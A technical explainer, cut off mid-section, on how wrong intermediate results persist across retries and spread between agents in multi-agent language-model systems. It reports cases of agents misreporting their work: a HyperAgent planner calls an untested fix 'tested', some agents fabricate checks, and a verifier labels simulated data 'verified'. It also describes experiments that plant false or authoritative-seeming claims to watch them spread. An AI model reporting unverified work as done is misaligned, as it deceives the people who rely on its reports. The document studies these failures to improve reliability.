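# How corrupted intermediate results survive retries in multi-agent language-model systems

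## What a system of agents carries from one attempt to the next

A multi-agent language-model system splits a task among several agents, which pass their results to one another. Each agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that supplies instructions, builds the model's input, runs its tools, stores state and decides when to retry. The model takes in text and outputs text, and it retains nothing between calls, so anything an agent seems to remember comes from its harness. The context is the text the harness assembles for the model's next step, and it normally includes the history of earlier steps. A downstream agent is one that uses another agent's output as its input.

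When a step fails, the harness often tries again, usually starting from intermediate state, which is everything later steps can read that the agents produced before the final result. This state is corrupted if part of it is wrong or someone has tampered with it, even if nothing has flagged the problem. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such systems break down, lists reliance on unreliable intermediate outputs among the failures of communication between agents. A retry that keeps such an output passes it to the next attempt.

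In a hypothetical purchasing system with three agents, an office needs 200 items at $5 each and has a budget of $300. The research agent looks up the price but enters it in a shared record as "$5 per box of ten". The planner reads the record, calculates that 20 boxes will cost $100, and approves the purchase. The buyer places the order, the seller charges $1,000, and the payment service refuses the charge because it is over budget. The harness registers a failed payment and runs the buyer again. The buyer reads the same record and approval, submits the same order, and is refused again. Neither the buyer nor the payment service has malfunctioned. The correct outcome was for the planner to reject the purchase, which retrying the payment step cannot achieve.

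### Where intermediate state lives

In the example, the wrong price is stored in one shared record, but in a working harness it would probably have reached several places by the time the payment failed.

A corrupted result most obviously persists in the context of each agent that has read it. Harnesses differ in how much of an agent's own past they put back into the context. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an experiment on how agents keep track of changing files, compared keeping the model's earlier reasoning and replies, keeping only the replies, and keeping only the commands it ran. Keeping only the replies is the default of the chat templates, the formatting rules that turn a conversation into model input. Under that default, an agent can still see its earlier conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. It can also see what its tools returned, which all three settings preserve. A downstream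 agent that receives only the conclusion can see neither the reasoning nor the tool outputs.

Harnesses shorten histories that are too long for the context. Many frameworks use a sliding window, which may discard early but important instructions, as Wang and colleagues note. Others replace old steps with a summary, which is called compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists the loss of user constraints during compaction as one way state becomes corrupted. A summary can therefore be corrupt because of what it omits. If the purchasing system's summary left out the $300 limit, the next step would go wrong even if every sentence in the summary were true.

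Working files (code, spreadsheets, drafts) change independently of the context. A tool call may alter a file before it fails, leaving part of the intended change in the file while the context records a failure. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that diagnosing the failed call doesn't establish whether the file changed.

Shared memory outlives any single context. Harnesses typically implement it as a database that retrieves entries by similarity of meaning, and several agents may write to it. An entry can be false from the start because nobody checked it before it was stored. It can also become outdated if it describes an older version of the work or conflicts with a later test result. When software merges entries, it can lose their provenance, the record of where each one came from, which makes a bad entry harder to trace.

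When one agent sends another a message, a copy stays in the recipient's context. Once the planner has told the buyer that the purchase is approved, correcting the planner's notes does not remove that message from the buyer's context.

Cached results are the easiest store to overlook. A cache saves results, such as a fetched web page or the output of a finished tool call, so that the system doesn't have to repeat the work. The server that runs the model also has a cache, the KV cache, which stores numerical results for text the model has already processed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit in which KV state left over from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. The discarded text was no longer in the request, so inspecting the context alone would not have revealed the problem.

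Checkpoints are saved copies of some or all of this state at one moment. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) sorts existing designs into framework-state checkpoints, which copy the framework's own records; workspace-state checkpoints, which copy the working files; and OS/VM-state checkpoints, which copy the operating system or virtual machine. Framework-state checkpoints hold conversation history, workflow progress, task outputs, agent memory and pending steps, but not the working files. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, makes checkpoints of this kind and by default saves one whenever a task completes, even if the task's answer is wrong.

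Finally, some state is stored in external services, such as the seller's order system, the payment provider, or a recipient's inbox. The harness can query these but does not control them.

No single store holds all of this, often by design. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, recommends one service for an agent's session files, another for workflow state and a third for custom checkpoint state. An operator who clears one may leave the other two unchanged.

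### Five kinds of retry

"Retry" covers any new attempt after a failure, and the word hides large differences in what the new attempt inherits.

To resend is to send the same request to the model again, usually after a technical error such as a timeout. The model receives identical text. (A failover sends the request to a different model or a different company's service instead.)

A system that continues works from the current state, with the failed attempt still in the context. The buyer would now see the refusal and might react to it, but would also still see an approved purchase and a price of $5 per box.

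Resuming means reloading the latest saved state after an interruption and continuing from there. In the purchasing system, the latest checkpoint was probably saved just after the planner's approval, so it contains both the wrong price and the decision based on it.

A restart clears the context and working files and begins again from the original task. Whether this discards a wrong price depends on which agents restart. If the whole purchasing system restarts, the research agent looks up the price again. If only the buyer restarts, its original task is to carry out the planner's approved order, which still contains the wrong price.

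Rewinding means returning to a chosen earlier checkpoint and continuing from there. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that rewinds context and files together. It discards everything in the context after the checkpoint and returns the working files to their state at that point. It restores the steps it keeps from a log instead of re-running them. It also inserts a message with notes accumulated over earlier rewinds, which deliberately carries some information from the abandoned attempts into the next one.

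Restarting and rewinding both discard some state, and "reset" is the common name for the two.

| Kind of retry | Context | Working files | Shared memory and caches | Other agents' finished outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resend | Same text again | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Continue | Stays, with the failed attempt in it | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Resume | Latest saved copy | Stay as they are, unless the checkpoint includes them | Stay as they are, unless the checkpoint includes them | Stay if the checkpoint includes them |
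| Restart | Original task only | Cleared | Stay, unless the harness clears them separately | Stay if one agent restarts; go if the whole system does |
| Rewind | Copy from the chosen checkpoint | Go back if the checkpoint includes them | Stay, unless the harness reverts them too | Those from before the checkpoint stay |

None of the five reverses an effect in an external service. Implementations differ most in the "unless" entries. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* says that a complete rollback requires the harness to remove or mark the aborted steps in both the working context and the stored session history, undo uncommitted memory writes, and clean up the inference server. A harness that does only part of this rewinds the visible conversation but leaves the agent other ways to reach the discarded material.

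### What current frameworks keep by default

LangGraph, a widely used framework from LangChain, represents a workflow as a graph whose nodes are operations such as a model call or a tool call. In the JavaScript version, according to LangChain's *Fault tolerance*, retries are off until a developer sets a retry policy for a node. An empty policy allows three attempts in total, with a wait of half a second before the second and one second before the third. Each attempt runs the whole node from the beginning. LangGraph discards anything the failed attempt wrote to the graph's state and starts the next attempt from the last committed state.

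This handles the failed step carefully but leaves the results of earlier steps unchanged. If each agent in the purchasing system were a node, LangGraph would discard the buyer's half-finished writes each time it failed, but all three attempts would start from the price that the research agent committed two nodes earlier.

For errors that the model might be able to correct, such as a tool call with invalid arguments, LangChain recommends that the node instead catch the error, write it into the state and route back to the agent, so that the model can see what went wrong. The developer has to build this pattern, labelled "continue" in the table, into the application.

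According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, a LangGraph run that resumes after a crash or provider outage loads the last successful checkpoint and replays from the beginning of the node where execution stopped. To avoid repeating work, it takes the results of tasks that had already finished from storage. How much it can recover depends on a setting. In "sync" mode, LangGraph saves a checkpoint before each next step starts. In "exit" mode, it saves only when the run ends or pauses for a human, so a crash in the middle leaves no intermediate state to recover.

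Conductor, an open-source workflow engine, also keeps finished work. When a model call fails because of a rate limit or an outage, the engine retries that call without rerunning earlier steps. Conductor's *Failure semantics for AI agents* describes a case that closely resembles the purchasing example. A model replies, but its output lacks a field that the next task needs. Conductor marks the model call as completed because the model responded, and the next task fails when it looks for the missing field. Conductor retries that task according to its policy but does not call the model again, so every attempt reads the same defective output.

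Conductor proposes adding a validation task immediately after the model call and, if validation fails, routing back to the model with a corrective prompt. This works well for a missing field, but "$5 per box of ten" has every required field and would pass a format check.

Even within one product, how much a retry keeps can depend on where the failure occurs. In Conductor, retrying an ordinary failed task keeps all completed upstream outputs. If a task inside a loop fails, the loop fails too, and retrying the loop restarts its history at iteration 1. A full restart runs the workflow from the beginning.

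AWS gives the same advice on recovery and is more explicit about the danger. Its *AGENTREL07-BP01 Design workflows in stages with incremental recovery* recommends a tool that restarts a failed workflow at the point of failure without re-executing the completed steps. It also warns developers against advancing to the next stage without validating the output, because errors then propagate, and recommends checks on quality as well as format. The vendors plainly know about the problem but leave the check to whoever builds the application, which is reasonable, since a general-purpose framework cannot check what a box of ten should cost. As a result, a step ordinarily counts as finished once it returns any output, and the framework then does not redo it when the workflow restarts.

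### Why retrying works in ordinary computing

These defaults make sense for the transient faults that engineers designed them to handle, such as a dropped connection, a briefly overloaded server, or two processes requesting the same resource at once. The conditions that cause a transient fault have probably changed by the next attempt, while a persistent fault is still there. A conventional program does the same thing when it gets the same input under the same conditions, so a retry can succeed only if something outside the program has changed. Waiting briefly before retrying takes little effort and allows time for such a change.

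Retrying assumes that the input is sound, and LangGraph's defaults reflect this. Its built-in rule retries after server-side errors and request timeouts, but not after HTTP statuses such as 400, 401, 403 and 404. These indicate that the request itself is malformed, unauthorized, forbidden or addressed to something that doesn't exist, which resending it would not fix. If the payment service in the example returned status 402, which some services use for a declined charge, this rule would not retry the buyer. That would avoid two futile attempts but leave the record wrong.

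*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error; it is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise. In the purchasing system, the fault is whatever made the research agent misread the price, the error is the entry in the shared record together with the $100 estimate derived from it, and the failure is the purchase that does not go through.

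Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system and so cause no failure. Suppose the office had needed 20 items instead of 200. The planner would have estimated $10, the seller would have charged $100, and the payment would have cleared. No retry would have followed, and the wrong price would have stayed in shared memory until a larger order came along.

The three terms also show why a retry may not fix the problem. A retry happens where the failure appears, but the error may have arisen several agents earlier. The fault can also be transient while the error is persistent. A language model's output usually involves some chance, so the research agent's misreading could have been a one-off, and the agent might well read the price correctly if it were retried. But it wrote the wrong price into a store that the harness keeps, and the buyer gets the second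 attempt, not the research agent.

### How often developers report state problems

The best available count comes from Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They collected 22,848 closed GitHub issues (developers' bug reports and requests) from 21 popular open-source projects. A language model flagged 2,335 of these as concerning multi-agent systems, and manual review cut the number to 944. Of these, 14.7% fell under "Memory & State Management", second only to orchestration and execution problems at 22.0%.

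That 14.7% is a share of reported issues, not the rate at which runs fail. The 944 issues also include feature requests (13.2%) and complaints about documentation. Most of the memory and state category involves systems that carried over too little, rather than systems that kept wrong state. Its two largest types are lost context (42 issues) and inconsistent state (36 issues), where, for instance, a second agent cannot see what the first one stored.

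Seven other issues are closer to the purchasing example. Rehman and colleagues classified them under error handling as "recovery failures," in which something goes wrong and the system does not roll back or clear the partial results. In one of them, from OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a guardrail (an automatic check on an agent's reply) raised an exception, but the reply that preceded it stayed in the session history, where a later step could read it. These seven are under 1% of the 944 issues. The true frequency could be much higher, because people report problems they notice, and they are unlikely to notice a wrong record that leads to a plausible result.

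## How one agent's error becomes another agent's premise

An agent's wrong statement does limited harm until other agents rely on it. By then the statement has often lost its source and any doubts attached to it, so a downstream agent treats the first agent's guess as fact.

### From a guess to a settled fact

HyperAgent is a programming system in which a planner hands work to a navigator, an editor and an executor. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) follows a single claim through one published HyperAgent run, whose task was to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. The bug made a slider block input to other controls.

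The executor wrote and ran a test script. The script opened an interactive window, and its only output was a message about a font cache. The executor noted that someone would have to operate the plot by hand. Even so, it reported to the planner that the problem "has been resolved", listed the interaction steps, and ended by calling the output "just an example". The planner thanked the executor for running the test, described the solution as tested, and ended the task.

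The trace contains no completed test of the slider. The planner received the caveat in the report but dropped it when writing its own conclusion. Anyone who later read only that conclusion would see the word "tested" and have no reason to doubt it.

Summaries can do the same damage. If a harness compacts a long history and drops "not checked" or changes it to "verified", the claim's meaning changes but the text still reads well. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the source, version and uncertainty of stored evidence when summarising it. In the purchasing system, the research agent stored "$5 per box of ten" without the seller's wording. If it had written "the page says $5, unclear whether each or per box", the planner would have had a reason to check again.

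The next step is adoption. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output logically implies the claim, or if removing or negating the claim in its context would invalidate its conclusion or action. The second condition covers agents that depend on a claim without repeating it. The buyer's order depends on the wrong unit price, because the planner would not have approved the purchase at the correct one. But the order may not mention a unit price, so searching it for the wrong one might find nothing.

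Finally, a claim becomes harder to correct once it has led to a plan or an action. Once the planner has recorded an approved purchase, later agents check their work against the approval and have no reason to reopen the seller's page. An action can have a similar effect even with only one agent. In a run from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software firm, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It later opened a conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex" followed by its question. From then until the run ended, it answered every prompt, 81 in all, by reporting that it was waiting for Alex Turner. The conversation header showed the wrong name, but the agent had sent a message and assumed it had asked the right person.

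### What 95 failed runs contain

Wang and colleagues took failed runs from two public collections of complete trajectories to find out how often real runs follow this kind of path. The first collection, Who&When, contains 184 failures on question-answering tasks. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent, produced 58 of them. CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of named experts for each question, produced the other 126. The second collection, MAD, supplied 19 candidate runs from seven systems. The researchers excluded seven runs longer than 200,000 characters.

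For each run, an annotator filled in 38 fields under a written protocol. The most important field is the origin, the earliest step with an error that carried through to the final failure. Other fields cover how agents reused the error, when the failure became visible, whether anything in the run contradicted the error, what response followed, and which controls might have caught it. The annotator must link each named step to a specific place in the trace so that a reader can check it.

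A separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each run in full and annotated it. The team completed 96 records within its budget and set one aside because that run's final answer was correct. That left 95 failed runs: 29 from Magentic-One, 59 from CaptainAgent and 7 from MAD.

Using a language model this way is the study's main weakness. The team has no figures for how often a human following the same protocol would agree with Claude, and Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 records. Existing human labels of the "decisive" mistake in every Who&When run provide a partial check. The origin Claude identified was within one step of that label in 52 of 88 runs. It was earlier than the label in 37, usually because a plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption and the decisive step acted on it. The two labels answer somewhat different questions, so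 an earlier origin isn't necessarily a disagreement.

With that caution, the errors in the Who&When runs entered early. The median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between origin and visible failure was 67% of the run. In steps, the median gap was only 5.5 because many of the runs are short, but the longest gap was 126.

Errors most often began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, which happened in 40 runs. In 25 runs, an agent made something up, such as a fact, a lookup result or a check it never performed. Some agents passed a placeholder like "path_to_local_copy" to a tool, which then reported success. In 10 runs, an agent misread or dropped an observation. In 10 CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. The agents that produced the answer never saw the real question, so restarting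 them from their assigned task would have given them the wrong question again.

In 74 of the 95 runs, later steps kept and reused the wrong state, which Wang and colleagues call contamination. The error typically passed through five recorded hops between its origin and the failure. It commonly began as a belief in one agent's plan or notes, passed to another agent in a message, and ended in an action based on that belief.

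How far an error travels seems to depend on its kind. In the Who&When runs, fabrications surfaced after a median of 5 steps, wrong decisions after 6, and misread observations after 8.5, though there were only 10 of these. Some errors are also easier for agents to notice. Wang and colleagues cite *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), which tested agents with deliberately faulty tools. Agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when a tool failed openly, but in only 59% when it returned a wrong but believable value, like the price in the purchasing system.

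### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure appeared. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs. In 41, it was part of an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent explicitly acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. Those 60 runs are 88% of the 68. In one of the 19, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

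In 29 runs (31%), an agent or tool flagged that something had gone wrong. The flag usually came from the agent that had erred or from its orchestrator, and came from a different agent in only 3 runs. In 14 other runs, an agent expressed some uncertainty, with a phrase like "please verify", but nobody followed it up. There was a response in 34 runs, mostly a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so an agent stuck in a loop soon entered a similar one.

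If the annotation is right, most of these failures did not come from missing information. The figures don't measure how often agents ignore evidence, because the sample contains only failed runs. When an agent notices a contradiction and clears out the error, the run is more likely to succeed and so be left out of the sample. Agents do sometimes repair their errors. In 11 runs Claude placed the origin later than the human label, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled mistake and a different one caused the failure.

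The annotator also judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error began would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in a plan, a task brief or a rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would repeat it. In the remaining four, the error had reached shared state, which restoring one agent does not change. The count of 56 may be too high, since a second attempt at a plan could come out differently. Wang and colleagues did not rerun any of the systems to check.

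Removing the first error would not always have prevented the failure. A second fault also led to the failure in 26 to 34 runs, depending on whether faults in the harness are counted.

### Which controls could have reached the error

For each run, the annotator listed the kinds of control that would have both detected the error and been able to act on the affected state, then picked the most direct one. The table gives Wang and colleagues' counts.

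| Control | What it involves | Would have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | A separate reviewer reads evidence the working agent did not use | 70 runs (74%) | 11 runs |
| Task contract | The goal, limits and acceptance criteria stay fixed from the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Re-checking against the environment | An agent confirms a belief against the actual page, file or service | 41 (43%) | 17 |
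| Stall and termination rules | The harness stops or escalates a run that makes no progress | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Provenance | Every stored fact keeps a link to its source | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | A person inspects the work and can veto it | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Runtime policy | Fixed rules screen each action before it happens | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | Software compares the result with a stated requirement | 20 (21%) | 8 |
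| Coordination protocol | The harness enforces rules for messages and handoffs | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Information-flow separation | Untrusted data cannot steer the agents' actions | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Checkpoint and restore | The harness returns to a saved state | 1 (1%) | 0 |

Provenance was most often the most direct control, mainly because a harness that stores only claims with a source would have rejected most of the fabrications. It might not have rejected the wrong price in the purchasing system, because the research agent had a source but misread it. Re-checking the seller's page would have been the better remedy there.

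Checkpoints rank last, with one run, although restoring an agent's state would have been enough in 35. The counts probably differ because a control must detect the error to qualify for the table, and checkpoints don't detect errors. Someone or something else must first recognise that the state is wrong and work out how far back to go.

The 74% for independent judges is perhaps the least reliable number in the table, though also the most appealing. It follows fairly directly from the finding that 72% of runs contained contradicting evidence, since a judge that reads all the evidence could in principle find the contradiction. But the working agents mostly had that evidence in their input too, and a judge is often also a language model, so it may miss the contradiction as well. All the counts in the table are judgements about what a control would have done, because nobody reran the systems with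 the controls added.

### Answers that no agent wrote

Wang and colleagues repeatedly found Magentic-One runs that ended in the same odd way. The orchestrator sent its model a request to update the progress record, the provider's content filter rejected the request with an HTTP 400 error, and the run crashed. The experiment script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

A text search of all 184 Who&When runs found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs and in none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. In 25 of the 26, the script supplied an answer. This is the study's firmest result because it doesn't depend on Claude's annotations. Human annotators had already blamed the orchestrator in 4 of those 25 runs and another agent, mostly the web surfer, in the other 21.

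Harnesses can therefore introduce false statements as well as pass them on. If a larger system had used Magentic-One as a component, it would have received those 25 answers in the same form as any other. An operator who trusted the labels would have looked for a fault in the web surfer.

### Planting an error and watching it spread

Published traces show an error's path only after someone has worked out where it began. In an experiment, researchers can introduce the error at a known point. Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source in the first agent's system-level instructions, then tracked the share of agents whose output relied on it.

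The six frameworks tested use three layouts. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange agents in a chain. LangGraph and CrewAI use a star, with a central agent directing the others. AutoGen and CAMEL use a mesh, in which agents broadcast to one another. The notice moved down the chains one agent at a time. In the stars, it reached the other agents as soon as the central agent adopted it, and in the meshes it reached nearly every agent within three message steps. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on it, including in set-ups where one agent was assigned to review the work.

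These results probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because an agent has good reason to trust its system-level instructions and can't easily check a notice about a moved data source from inside a conversation. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues put a bare false claim into an ordinary message. In almost every setting, the claim reached the final product in very few runs. The clear exception was MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics and logic problems, at 46.7%. A statement's apparent authority seems to matter a great deal, since presenting the claim as company policy, a form of deliberate tampering, raised the rate to between 85% and 100% in most settings outside CrewAI.

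How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In a star, an error that started with the central agent reached every agent in both frameworks, while one that started with a worker reached an average of 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The central agent receives a worker's error first and can stop it, but its own errors go straight to everyone. The planner in the purchasing system was also placed to stop the error, but it had no information showing that the price was wrong.

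Xie and colleagues also fitted a simple model, much like those that epidemiologists use for infections. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the false claim at round t. Then:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

Here β is the probability that an upstream agent holding the claim passes it on in a given round, δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it, and the product covers all the agents whose output agent i reads. The first term represents agents that keep the claim, and the second those that newly adopt it.

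For the mesh, the best fit was β = 0.37, meaning that an agent that reads the output of one affected agent would adopt the claim with probability 0.37 in that round. With three affected agents, the probability is 1 − 0.63³, or about 0.75. A mesh can therefore spread an error quickly even though each link is fairly weak. In the chain, β was 0.92, so nearly every handoff passed the claim on.

The fitted values of δ were all between 0 and 0.025, so agents in these experiments rarely rejected the notice once they had accepted it.

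The model also gives a warning sign for early growth, β ρ(A) > δ. The spectral radius, ρ(A), is calculated from the map of which agents read which, and is larger when agents feed back into one another more densely. For a strictly one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero, so the condition is never met, even though an error can travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues call the measure a heuristic and say it doesn't guarantee anything about a deployed system.

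Extra connections between agents help when some of them carry the correct information, but do harm when they all lead back to the same mistake. Wang and colleagues cite *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced faults into messages between agents across 29,000 executions. Systems with a flat layout, where correct information could reach an agent by another path, still completed 53% of tasks, while sequential and hierarchical systems completed about 3%. In the experiment, 21% of failures gave no immediate signal.

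### The cost of noticing late

The longer an error goes uncorrected, the more work is built on it. Xie and colleagues intervened at different points in a workflow and counted the rounds of output the error had already affected. The average was 1.0 when they intervened at message step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This count would grow with time almost by definition, so it measures how much material needs revisiting and doesn't show that a late correction is less likely to succeed.

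Noticing an error is also not enough to stop it from spreading. The same team built a filter that sits between agents, splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictory ones back for rewriting. In its strictest mode, the full filter kept the planted claim out of the final product in 94% of runs on average. When the team left the checks running but removed the part that blocks or returns bad claims, the figure fell to 3.1%, barely above the 2.2% with no filter. That version still used 34,991 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run, against 7,365 without a filter. It detected bad claims but passed them on, much as the agents in the 95 failed runs flagged errors and kept working from them.

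### When later agents correct the error

Other experiments were more encouraging. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The team tracked the models' own errors in these runs and did not plant any.

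The study split each answer into claims and scored how far the claims lacked support, from 0 (fully supported) to 1. The average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last in three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in two-agent chains. The study also matched claims between one answer and the next. Agents had corrected 35.2% of the claims, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% wrong and made 7.3% worse.

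Some of the improvement came from agents deleting claims outright, which happened to 11.4% of them. Agents also "overcorrected" 3.8% of the claims, distorting or removing something that had been right. Average factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769. A later agent can make an answer safer by leaving claims out, which may suit an encyclopaedia question but would be a poor way to handle a budget limit.

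GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches the average for agents in first place, and LLaMA's matches the average for agents in third place, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA always went last in the main experiment. The falling scores could therefore reflect the switch to a model that makes fewer unsupported claims, as well as any correction of earlier claims.

Jamshidi and colleagues also varied the order of the models, which helps separate the effect of model choice from that of correction. Chains that ended with LLaMA had the lowest (best) final scores, at 0.263 and 0.271, so the choice of model clearly matters. But chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, against an average of about 0.418 when GPT-5.3 went first. The same model did better when it could revise others' work, so at least part of the correction looks real.

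Agents corrected a lot here and almost nothing in the experiment with the outdated notice. The most likely explanation is that here they had information to check claims against. Models learn a lot about photosynthesis in training, and every agent in the chain could see the original question. An agent that reads about a moved data source, or the price of a box, has no such background knowledge. Neither team tested this explanation directly, but it fits the 95 failed runs, where passing work to another agent achieved little unless that agent consulted the evidence.

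### Predicting where an error will do damage

If agents differ in how readily they pass errors on, measuring each agent should help predict how the whole system behaves. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They ran the same question with and without a planted error, then used another language model to score how much each agent's input and output changed between the two runs. The scores cover factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the source, and irrelevance to the task.

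They used these scores to estimate how strongly upstream changes affect each agent's input, and how strongly changes in that input affect the agent's output. They then multiplied the effects along each path and added the results across paths. Suppose there is only one type of error, the planner passes on 0.8 of a change, and the buyer passes on 0.5 of what it receives. The final output would then show 0.4 of the original change. The actual method uses matrices instead of single numbers because one type of error can lead to another. For example, if one agent invents a source, the next agent's answer may contain a factual error.

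Yu and colleagues tested the method with three Qwen models on six workflows, including chains, voting, debate and meshes. The method ranked the test conditions from least to most susceptible, and its ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured one, where 1 is a perfect match. A regression that predicted the outcome directly reached 0.47. The behaviour of individual agents thus predicted an error's route through these systems fairly well. However, the score measures how much the content changes, and a large change does not always make the final answer wrong.

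The method can also help separate the agent that introduced a problem from those that inherited it. For each agent, it takes the drop in performance and subtracts the part that the agents upstream can account for. The agent with the largest remainder is the one to fix. In the purchasing system, the planner and the buyer both performed badly, but a wrong price upstream would explain most of that, which should leave the research agent with the largest remainder.

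When Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to the agent that the method picked out, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, with 16% more tokens used. The baseline systems had no retrieval, so this figure alone doesn't separate the effect of choosing the right agent from the effect of having the documents.

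## Why more attempts do not remove the error

If the purchasing system ran the buyer a hundred times, the payment service would refuse the payment every time, because the buyer's input makes success impossible. That case is extreme. More often, each attempt has some chance of succeeding, so it seems that enough attempts should eventually produce a correct result.

More attempts may not remove an error, for two reasons. First, a harness retries only work that a check has rejected, so if an error passes the check, the work is not retried. Second, when an agent continues after a failure, the model reads the failed attempt before trying again, which can make another failure more likely. The first reason follows from simple probability, but the second is a claim about how models behave, and the evidence for it varies a lot in quality.

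### Errors that pass the check

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop familiar to most harness developers. At each step, an agent produces a candidate result, and a check accepts or rejects it. The loop keeps the first accepted candidate and moves on to the next step. If the check rejects R candidates in a row, the run stops. The loop discards rejected candidates, so every attempt at a step starts from the same accepted state.

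A step's rejection rate, ρ, is the probability that the check rejects a candidate. Its accepted-state error, α, is the share of accepted candidates that are wrong. Suppose an agent gets a step right 70% of the time, and a fairly good check passes 98% of right results and 4.7% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 700 are right and 686 of those pass, while 300 are wrong and 14 of those pass. The check therefore accepts 700 candidates and rejects 300, so ρ is 0.3. Of the 700 accepted, 14 are wrong, so α is 0.02.

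Raising R does not change α. On the first attempt, the loop accepts a right result with probability 0.686 and a wrong one with probability 0.014. It makes another attempt only if the check rejects the previous one, which happens with probability 0.3, so both probabilities are multiplied by 0.3 for the second attempt and again for the third. Their ratio stays the same. More attempts make the loop more likely to accept a result, but 2% of accepted results are wrong however many attempts are allowed.

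A step goes well if the check accepts a candidate within R attempts, which has probability 1 − ρ^R, and if that candidate is right, which has probability 1 − α. When the rates are the same at every step and no later step repairs an accepted error, the chance that all T steps complete correctly is:

P(all correct) = [(1 − α)(1 − ρ^R)]^T

The table applies this to a 20-step run with α = 0.02 and ρ = 0.3, on the assumption that the check still rejects 30% of candidates after an error has passed it.

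| Attempts allowed per step | Run stops before the end | Run finishes, all steps correct | Run finishes with an error in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 42.2% | 38.6% | 19.2% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 63.6% | 31.7% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 66.8% | 33.2% |

The first few extra attempts greatly raise the chance of a fully correct run, but attempts beyond about five add little because that chance can never exceed 0.98^20, or 67%. More attempts also raise the share of all runs that finish with an error, from almost nothing to a third. This is because retrying turns visible stops into finished runs, and a third of finished runs are wrong at every setting of R. An operator might reasonably prefer some of the stops, since a stopped run prompts someone to look for the problem.

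For a 95% chance of a fully correct run, α must be below 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%, in a run of 20 steps, and below about 0.05% in a run of 100. Only a better agent or a better check can make α that small. A stricter check will usually reject more right results as well, but retries can make up for those rejections. Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical run of 100 steps in which the check rejects half of all candidates, but only 0.02% of the results it accepts are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, at least 95.6% of runs complete correctly, and the average run needs fewer than 200 attempts in total.

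The formula gives a guaranteed minimum for systems in general and is exact only under the conditions above. A real system can do better if a later agent notices and repairs an accepted error. The experiments that accompany the theorem don't test it. The calculation also assumes that each step has a check, but in the frameworks described earlier, a step ordinarily counts as finished once it returns any output, so α is the agent's own error rate. The research agent's price lookup was such a step, and no setting of R would have affected it.

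An accepted error can also use up retries in later steps, as the wrong price did when the harness reran the buyer. Liu and colleagues include such paths when they calculate the cost of a run, because they can no longer assume that most candidates will pass once a wrong result is in the state.

### Yang's model of contaminated retries

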